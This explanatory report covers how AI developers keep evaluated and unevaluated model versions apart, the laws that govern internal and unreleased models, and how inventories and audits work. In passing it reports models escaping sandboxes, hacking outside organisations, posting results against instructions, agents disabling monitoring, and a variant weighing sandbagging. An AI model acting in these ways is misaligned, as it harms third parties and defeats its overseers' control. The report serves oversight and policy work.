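# Keeping evaluated and unevaluated AI models apart, and auditing the separation

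## Why developers run models they have not cleared for release

Separating evaluated from unevaluated AI models is a safety practice in which a developer keeps the versions of a model that have passed safety testing for a particular use apart from those that have not, with different staff, access rights and records for each. An outside auditor can then check whether the separation is real. The practice is needed because OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors run many versions of their newest models at once, and the public uses only one or two of them.

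Every version of a model is built around its weights, a large file of numbers set during training. Users never interact with the weights alone. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), safety filters, tools such as a web browser, inference settings (such as how long the model may reason) and routing (rules for which model receives a request). The weights and these additions together make up the configuration. A developer can change what a model does by changing any one of the additions, without changing the weights.

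### How one model becomes many

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners, beginning with members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with the release, states that the two have the same weights but different safeguards.

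Fable 5 runs behind classifiers that automatically screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train another model on Fable 5's answers (distillation), and work on building frontier language models. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant classifiers.

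The difference shows up in test scores. On tasks such as writing exploits for software flaws, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because Opus 4.8 usually answers them. The same weights can therefore have two very different but accurate scores for hacking ability, so anyone reading the results has to know which configuration the testers used.

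Other versions came before these two. During training, engineers save snapshots of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Anthropic tests several of them to follow the trend, and it bases its final risk judgement on that trend and on the release candidates, the late snapshots that it might ship. Testers also use a variant trained to refuse less, often called "helpful-only", to find out what the model can do.

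Developers give some versions to particular outsiders. A trusted-access release, such as Mythos 5, has fewer restrictions and goes only to vetted users. Developers offer these releases because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Jacobs reported in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that about 150 organisations had received an earlier model, Mythos Preview, since April, and that its users had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. A government variant is a configuration that a developer gives a state body on special terms, for that body's own work or for official testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested the June model's cyber skills and the strength of its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that such institutes receive models without safeguards, under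 strict security.

The public release comes last, and the product can change even after that. On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic kept the product's name but reissued its system card because it had changed how the classifiers for frontier AI development behave. In September, the company again released a model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

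When a model refuses every question about pathogens, a tester can't find out what it knows about them. That knowledge matters because an attacker could still get past the refusals by jailbreaking the model (using a prompt that defeats its safeguards), retraining it, or stealing weights that have no safeguards. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to report separate measurements of a model's dangerous capabilities before any safeguards are added and of how well the safeguards hold.

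The researchers tried the idea on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with chemistry questions that were close to dangerous topics but mild enough not to set off the filters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The models are old now and the researchers call their risk thresholds arbitrary, but the results still show that two models can look equally dangerous on a knowledge test and differ widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests.

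In an uplift trial, testers compare people who have a model with people who do not. Anthropic ran one on chemical weapons with Mythos 5, giving seven chemists with doctorates access to the model and three others only the internet. Outside experts graded their plans, and the group with the model did significantly better, although a trial of ten people is very small. If the model's refusals had been in place, the trial would have measured mostly the refusals.

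The participants in these trials, like the experts whom Anthropic asked to probe the model for weapons uses, worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, so part of the evidence for the released model comes from a different model. Anthropic did not compare that snapshot directly with the final Mythos 5, but it expects the risk-relevant capabilities "to have been broadly similar". It also noticed that the helpful-only variant considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, though it does not think this changes the conclusions. These views are reasonable, but they are judgements.

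To find out how dangerous its model is, a developer has to build a version that will help with weapons questions, keep it on its own servers, and give staff and outside specialists access to it.

### Why staff get new models first

Staff also use unreleased models for ordinary work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. A narrower definition is more useful for deciding what needs clearance. Under it, a model is internally deployed when the developer's staff, or AI agents acting for them, use it for practical work rather than testing.

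According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, frontier companies generally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before the public hears of them, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

One reason is that real work exposes faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new evaluations. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists partly because its staff had used the model extensively before release and had seen where it fell short.

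The other reason is to gain an advantage over competitors. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a model that can do part of their job is very valuable internally, and the leading company can use it to extend its lead. They expected that companies might use some systems only internally and never release them. By July 2026, extensive internal use was evident. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* cites OpenAI's disclosure that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

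An internal model can therefore differ from the public one in more than age. According to Stix and colleagues, it may also have different safeguards and permissions, be accessible to different people and AI systems, and do different work, which may include building its successor.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

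In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. It cannot yet rely on a model's alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its developer intends), so it uses isolation and monitoring instead. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

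Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work, which requires looser isolation. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports, from the same post, that staff can then let the model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI accepts that this access increases the risk. It relies more on alignment, controls built into the surrounding system, and real-time monitoring for problems such as data leaks and attempts to bypass security limits. OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

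External deployment opens the model to people and organisations outside the company, so the number of users jumps. But the model gained much of its reach one stage earlier, when it first interacted with live systems inside the company.

OpenAI's rules have moved toward earlier checks. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* required sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. Only at the next level, "Critical", did it also require safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. The November scheme adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use. OpenAI decides how demanding that review is. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

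### What "evaluated" means

An evaluated deployment uses a model in an exact configuration that has passed the safety evaluation required for that use. An unevaluated deployment uses a configuration that nobody has evaluated, or that has passed evaluation only for a narrower use. Both terms depend on the configuration and the use, so the same weights can be in both kinds of deployment at the same time. The table applies the terms to Anthropic's June model. The third and fifth rows are hypothetical.

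| Configuration | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights with Fable 5's classifiers | General public | Evaluated |
| Final weights with Mythos 5's lighter safeguards | Vetted partners | Evaluated |
| Final weights with Mythos 5's lighter safeguards | General public, under the name Fable 5 | Unevaluated |
| Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Biologists probing for weapons uses | A test, so no deployment |
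| Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Staff writing everyday code | Unevaluated |

"Evaluated" means cleared for a stated use, not safe. Anthropic cleared Fable 5 for the public while treating the underlying model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that its safeguards made the catastrophic risk low "but still not negligible". Biologists, chemists and outside specialists spent long hours testing the helpful-only snapshot, but it remains unfit for general use because its whole purpose is to comply with requests.

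Evidence from one configuration can apply to another, but only for some questions. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is fair for a tendency that comes from the weights, but it would be badly wrong for hacking ability, as the cyber scores show. Smaller parts of a configuration, such as the system prompt, also matter. Anthropic found that the June model had got worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and addressed this largely by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer service. A business that calls the same weights with its own system prompt would not automatically get the fix.

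### The harms that separation is meant to prevent

The simplest failure is that an untested version reaches users under a tested version's name. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a missing classifier or a wrong routing rule could cause this without any change to the weights. A customer might notice only that the product complied with more requests. The stakes are high because Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

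Misuse by insiders is a separate problem. Transformer describes the worry that a researcher with bad intentions who works with helpful-only variants could give weights to a foreign government or use a model for a cyberattack. An intruder who gets an employee's access could do much the same. Anthropic concedes that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unsafeguarded biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights, though it does not believe such attackers are currently making this a priority. Separation cannot remove the danger, but it can reduce the number of people and accounts whose access could be misused.

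Internal use can also unintentionally harm people outside the company. The long-task model that OpenAI pulled back had ignored an instruction to keep benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code site. The post did little damage, but a model that behaved the same way with access to more sensitive material could do a lot.

### Is internal use just product testing?

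There is a reasonable case that running uncleared models internally needs no special treatment. Companies often try out unreleased products on their own staff, and this rarely hurts anyone else. Transformer compares it to a carmaker letting employees drive souped-up trucks around a locked arena, where only the drivers are at risk. Internal use also helps developers find faults before the public does, and OpenAI's paused model is consistent with this. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it a good sign that the company had taken down a well-liked system even though this slowed its own progress somewhat. The worst incidents may also reflect one company's bad habits. In DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls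 the trouble "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, with its weak security and sloppy training, though he adds that its competitors are not much better.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while its developer still holds it. Thieves can take the model, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys come before sale because the main risk of those products falls on the buyer, but testing an AI model just before release does nothing about harm that has already happened. Ending the model's use does not remove the whole risk either, because thieves could still steal the weights. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict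 security starts long before deployment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the publication Transformer the example of a new aeroplane that crashes during a test flight onto people who were never passengers.

By late 2026 the reply rested on actual incidents rather than analogy. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the New York Times counted a dozen or so incidents in which OpenAI systems acted without instruction, including some attempts to breach outside organisations. California's attorney general alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents in a lawsuit, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some of these incidents happened in testing, so they are more direct evidence against the idea of a sealed test environment than against staff use. But a model used for work inside the company typically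 has wider access than one in a sandbox.

Developers now largely accept that models can pose risks even when they are not released. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, an August 2026 statement, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic told the news site Axios in November that withholding a model from the public does not by itself make the model safe.

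The product-testing view still seems right on one point, that internal use teaches developers things they could not learn otherwise, and METR does not propose to ban it. The value of those lessons depends on what the company does with them. thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing its model but warns that a developer who patches each new symptom without fixing the cause is setting up a larger failure later. METR sets a modest minimum, which is that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, so that a model has to be cleared for staff use as it is for other uses.

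## Which laws and commitments cover internal and unreleased models

METR's minimum is to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. None of the four main laws on frontier AI clearly requires that much. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write, publish and follow their own rules for internal use. The European Union asks for more, but its rules are unclear about models that never leave the company. Under all four laws, a developer's duties for a version of a model depend mostly on who can use it and for what purpose.

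### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act share most of their text. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both address catastrophic risk, meaning a serious risk that a model will contribute to killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

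The key word in both acts is "deploy". Under SB 53, reproduced in the legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Staff use does not count, and neither does giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to vetted partners counts as a deployment, as the public release does, because the partners are third parties using the model for their own work. Giving the model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing does not count as one.

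Separate duties apply to internal use. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use and from models that get around oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally" and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

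Maheshwari and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer can write a weak one, but it must then follow what it wrote, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep helpful-only variants on separate servers with their own access lists. An engineer who copies one to a shared cluster could put the company in breach of state law. If the rule appeared only in an internal memo, breaking it might have no legal consequence.

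Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every quarter unless that office agrees to a different schedule. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement identifying themselves before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

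Compliance staff may find outdated figures in summaries of the New York law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still lists a threshold of 100 people and a test of $100 million in computing costs, but the amended law has a threshold of 50 people and no cost test.

Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to defeat monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's systems without its developer having to report it under these laws.

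### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois followed the same template in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the mandatory independent audit as the law's most notable addition. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

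The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

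Under the bill text, the audit covers the developer's compliance with one section, which contains the requirements for the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. Separation rules that a developer writes into its framework fall within the audit, because that section requires the developer to comply with its framework. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them. Levi and colleagues describe the audit slightly more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations.

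Illinois requires the framework and the audit from 2028, but the duty to send quarterly internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency has no delayed start. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the act's effective date, so a cautious developer would plan to send its first summaries in 2027.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act regulates both AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. The most capable models count as having "systemic risk", and their providers must assess and reduce that risk. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. The code binds only the companies that sign it. Other developers must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

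It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that only the developer's staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that the act's definition of putting a system into service includes the provider's "own use". That supports coverage, but the definition refers to use in the Union, so coverage is less clear for a model used only by engineers in San Francisco. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, exempts some models used for purely internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the exemption may not apply to frontier models.

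The code is clearer. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, it defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk to assess, and requires protection against insiders and against models copying themselves to outside systems. Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model.

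A signatory's Model Report to the European AI Office describes how the model has been used, for instance in developing or overseeing other models. Kwon and Casper find that this report is due only when the signatory places the model on the market. The office may therefore never receive one for a model that stays internal. For such a model, it mainly receives a high-level description of the company's processes.

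### Exemptions for research and national security

A developer can have a legal reason to keep versions of a model apart, because some uses are exempt from regulation. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists two exemptions from the EU AI Act: research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market, and systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The act also exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research.

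The exemption for work before release fits checkpoints and helpful-only variants that testers probe in a sandbox. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it ends when the developer places the model on the market or puts it into service. If staff also use the same checkpoint to review code for a live product, the company will find it hard to defend calling the work research. Kwon and Casper cite scholars who warn that companies could avoid their duties by structuring commercial work as research. A company relying on the exemption in good faith needs access lists and usage logs that separate research from commercial use, or it will have little evidence to show a regulator who doubts that the work is research.

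The military exemption applies only where the purpose is "exclusively" exempt, and Recital 24 sets out how the act treats systems that also serve other purposes. If a provider markets a system or puts it into service for both exempt and non-exempt purposes, the act applies and the provider must ensure that the system complies. If someone uses a system built for defence in civilian work or policing, even temporarily, the act applies and that user becomes responsible for compliance. A defence ministry's use of a mixed-purpose system for defence remains outside the act.

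A developer that sells one hosted system to both a defence ministry and a police force cannot claim the exemption for that system. It has a much better claim if it builds a separate system for the ministry, with its own configuration and accounts. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart, so even a government-only system can be a borderline case. The exemption's wording also covers AI systems rather than models, so the developer keeps its duties for the underlying model if it sells that model elsewhere in the EU.

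The American state laws have no general exemption for research, and their definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risk from developing and storing a model. But the definition excludes lawful federal activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A developer may therefore have fewer obligations for a government variant than for the commercial version with the same weights.

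The table shows how the rules apply to typical versions from a large developer. The EU column assumes a model with systemic risk.

| Version and use | California, New York and Illinois | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint that staff test in a sandbox | Security of weights and incident reporting, but no transparency report | Probably exempt under the act; signatories still have duties under the code |
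| Helpful-only variant with outside testers | Not deployed if evaluation is the main purpose | Probably exempt, unless testing happens in real-world conditions |
| New model that staff use for practical work | Framework and internal-use summaries | Unclear under the act; covered by the code |
| Trusted-access release | Deployed, so a transparency report is due | Covered if supplied in the EU |
| Separate system for a defence ministry | Usually deployed, with some relief for federal work | System exempt if its purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security |
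| Public release | Deployed, so a transparency report is due | Covered if supplied in the EU |

Illinois's framework duty doesn't take effect until 2028, after the others. The state laws largely let developers decide, in their own frameworks, how much they can change a version before it needs a new report.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, before New York amended its law and Illinois passed one. They identify three gaps, which New York's amendment and the Illinois law have only partly closed.

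SB 53 and the RAISE Act did not define "extensive" internal use, and neither do the amended New York text and the Illinois act, which copied the phrase. This has limited consequences because the word appears only in the requirement that the framework describe how the developer reviews its safeguards. The duties to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries apply to internal use of any extent. A more serious weakness is that the statutes require developers to summarise "any assessment" they make but do not specify when they must make one, so a developer with a vague framework could have very little to send.

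The gap in timing is harder to dismiss. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools through February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company judged each change too small to disclose. Quarterly reporting can be slow even without gradual changes. Maheshwari and colleagues date Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview from February 24 to April 7, 2026, and those six weeks can fit entirely between two quarterly summaries. New York and Illinois give the regulator a say over the schedule, but developers in all three states still decide what counts as a substantial modification.

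The remaining gap Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators cannot see for themselves which internal models exist or what they do. Internal models usually don't generate the complaints, press coverage and outside research that public products do. California and New York receive summaries but have no way to check them. New York's disclosure statement identifies the developers but not their internal models.

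Illinois has done the most here. From 2028, an independent auditor can examine unredacted material and test whether the company followed its own framework, but the state receives only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. California and Illinois also protect employees who manage safety risks if they report violations. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in New York's act, which weakens one of the few ways a regulator there could learn about an undisclosed internal model.

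### What a useful internal-use report contains

The statutes let developers decide almost all of what goes into the quarterly summaries. In April 2026, Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a single standard for California, New York and the EU. It has no legal force and deliberately goes beyond what the law requires.

They want each report to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that internal use is acceptably safe. The case deals separately with a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses, steals or alters a model. For each threat, the developer examines means (the ability to cause harm), motive (the inclination to cause it) and opportunity (the chance to do so undetected). The table gives some of the evidence they ask for.

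| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acting on its own | Tests of dangerous skills and of covert reasoning | Tests that appear to offer an unmonitored chance to misbehave; past misbehaviour | Permissions, monitoring and security tests |
| Employee or contractor | How much more the model helps than public ones do | Vetting and records of security violations | Number of people with each level of access; logging |

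The argument that a model lacks the means to do harm is the most likely to fail over time, because models keep getting more capable. Separation matters most for arguments that a model lacks the opportunity, since fewer people and fewer permissions leave fewer chances to do harm. Maheshwari and colleagues think these opportunity arguments are strongest when the developer regularly tests its own controls by attacking them. In the long run, they expect to rely more on evidence of motive, which is hard to measure because models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

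A system needs a report if it poses more risk than anything the developer has released publicly, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If a change seriously undermines the existing safety case, the developer sends a full update within 14 days. For Mythos Preview, a 14-day deadline counted from February 24 would have fallen on March 10, four weeks before the public announcement. Quarterly reports cover small changes that add up over time. The developer sends details about insider threats to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use them as a guide.

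This is a better design than the statutory minimum, particularly because the deadline follows the change in risk. But it still relies on the developer to judge its own risk level. The safety case also only has to show that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI, so a more dangerous internal model could pass as public models become more dangerous.

### Voluntary promises and the suit against OpenAI

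Developers have also made promises that no regulator can enforce directly. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include assessing risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. But if a company puts the same controls in its published framework, California can penalise it for failing to follow them.

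An AI developer that breaks its promises can still be sued under older laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it developed and tested its models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", given a flawed test environment and poor oversight. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is suing under its general law against unfair competition and for public nuisance. It seeks $2,500 for each proven violation, so the court orders it also seeks may matter more than the fines.

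The suit matters for unreleased models because much of the alleged harm happened during testing. SB 53 requires no transparency report for testing, and the EU act largely exempts it. If California wins, calling a use "research" will not protect a developer whose experiments reach other people's computers. The complaint also covers use by staff. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

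OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the claims. For a company that publicly promises to keep its model versions apart, the most important allegation is that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, because a claim like that depends on whether a company's internal practice matched its public statements.

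## Listing every model version and deciding which ones an evaluation covers

A developer that promises to keep its model versions apart first needs a complete list of them. The people who later divide the staff, restrict access and audit the result all work from this list, so they will miss any version it leaves out. A good public example is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's February assessment of catastrophic risk from all its models, including those that only staff use.

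### What Anthropic listed in February 2026

The inventory has eight entries. Three cover individual commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), and five cover categories of models, one of which is older commercial models. For each entry, Anthropic describes where people reach the model (its "surfaces"), how they use it, how capable it is and what the company knows about its alignment. Anthropic is most candid about the four categories other than older commercial models.

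| Category | Surfaces | Use | Alignment evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov, for national-security customers | Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds | Varied; "we do not currently monitor usage" | Sonnet 4.5 version roughly in line with ordinary Sonnet 4.5; others "unknown" |
| Other fine-tuned models, made by Anthropic or customers | Anthropic's own service and Amazon Bedrock | Limited, generally small-scale | "Not evaluated" |
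| Internal models | Internal only | Producing training data, scoring answers for training, research | Varies; Anthropic discusses only the most relevant one |
| Small models for narrow jobs | Various | Detecting misuse, for example | "Not evaluated" |

Anthropic groups models because many have so little capability or use that it considers their risk low regardless of alignment. Grouping is reasonable for minor research models, which would otherwise make the list too long, but it works less well when a claim covers a whole group. Anthropic states that no internal model is more capable than Opus 4.6 and that none has comparable access to tools and systems. An outsider can't check either claim without a list of the models in the group, and a single exception could matter more than the rest of the group combined.

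A developer can publish categories of model versions and keep the full list internal. The public version is more useful if it also gives the number of models in each category and names the most capable one. Anthropic named the most capable base model for two categories, Sonnet 4.5 for Claude Gov and Haiku 4.5 for the other fine-tuned models. Anthropic did not think Haiku 4.5 needed its stronger set of protections, which gives readers a rough upper limit on how dangerous an unevaluated version of it is likely to be.

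### What changed in later reports

The claim that no internal model exceeded Opus 4.6 soon became outdated, because Anthropic began using the more capable Mythos Preview internally in late February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report's claims cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview in April. In May, Anthropic (2026) refined its policy on updates about individual models between its regular reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months.

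Anthropic's next company-wide report came out on August 14. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a detailed commentary, it describes two internal models separately. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is for internal use only. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily. A model this capable and heavily used needs its own entry, so the separate descriptions are an improvement on February's single category.

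The August report also disclosed problems with safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months. An inventory that recorded filters once for each model, instead of once for each surface, would not have shown this gap. According to thezvi, the report also disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

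The report covers events only up to July 15, a month before publication. thezvi comments that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Models change so quickly that an inventory needs a date on every entry.

### How to build the inventory

It is better to build the list from the company's computers than from product names, because two products can share the same weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, and one name can cover several versions over time. Engineers list every set of weights in storage and every model running on the company's servers. They then compare this list with the company's contracts with governments and vetted partners, the models that cloud companies host for it, and the versions that customers have fine-tuned. Anything that appears in one place but not another needs an explanation. Much of this work can be automated. Security plans that Anthropic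 set out in 2024, for example, included automated scanning to list all of its software components.

Each entry should cover one configuration in one use, because an evaluation clears one configuration for one use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* groups the information developers should give about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The table turns these topics into fields and fills them in for Claude Gov with information from Anthropic's February report.

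| Field | What to record | February information on Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Snapshot identifier and date of the entry | No identifier |
| Base model | The exact model it came from | Sonnet 4.5 for the main version |
| Changes | Fine-tuning, its purpose and its compute; other changes to the configuration | Light fine-tuning to refuse less in classified work; no compute figure |
| Users and purpose | Who may use it, and for what | People with at least Secret clearance, for varied uses |
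| Surfaces | Every route by which users reach it | Two classified Amazon clouds |
| Safeguards | Filters and limits on each surface | No separate field |
| Evaluation status | Which tests, on which snapshot, for which use and which risk | Behavioural audit of the Sonnet 4.5 version |
| Monitoring | Share of use that someone or something checks, and how | None |
| Owner | The person who answers for the entry | No name |

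Anthropic may keep the missing details internally, and some do not belong in a public document, but an auditor would need all of them.

An inventory needs separate fields for changes to a model and for the safeguards around it, because developers can weaken either one. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. It said the models were running without the usual classifiers and monitoring but still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions. If an inventory labelled both kinds of model "safeguards removed", readers couldn't tell whether a given model would still refuse a request by itself.

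A simple yes or no also tells an auditor very little about monitoring. The answer would be yes for Anthropic's system in February, when one Claude model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code, the company's coding tool, made for over 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

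Signatures give an auditor definite claims to test, so the owner of each entry should sign it. Someone who is responsible for safety but not for the product's launch date should then sign the whole list as complete as of a given date, and the head of infrastructure should confirm that it matches what the servers run. Signatories should write "unknown" where they don't know, as Anthropic did for some versions of Claude Gov.

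After the July disclosure, the office of US Representative Casar asked in a letter which models, evaluation types and time period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered. A dated inventory would make that question much easier to answer.

### Anthropic's checks on two variants

In the February report, Anthropic looked more closely at the reduced-refusal variant and the main Claude Gov model, the two models that fitted its general argument least well. Both are lightly fine-tuned versions of commercial models that Anthropic had already assessed, so it expected the earlier evidence about capabilities and behaviour during training to carry over. It ran only an automated behavioural audit on each, in which an AI investigator puts the tested model into a range of situations and another model scores how the tested model behaves.

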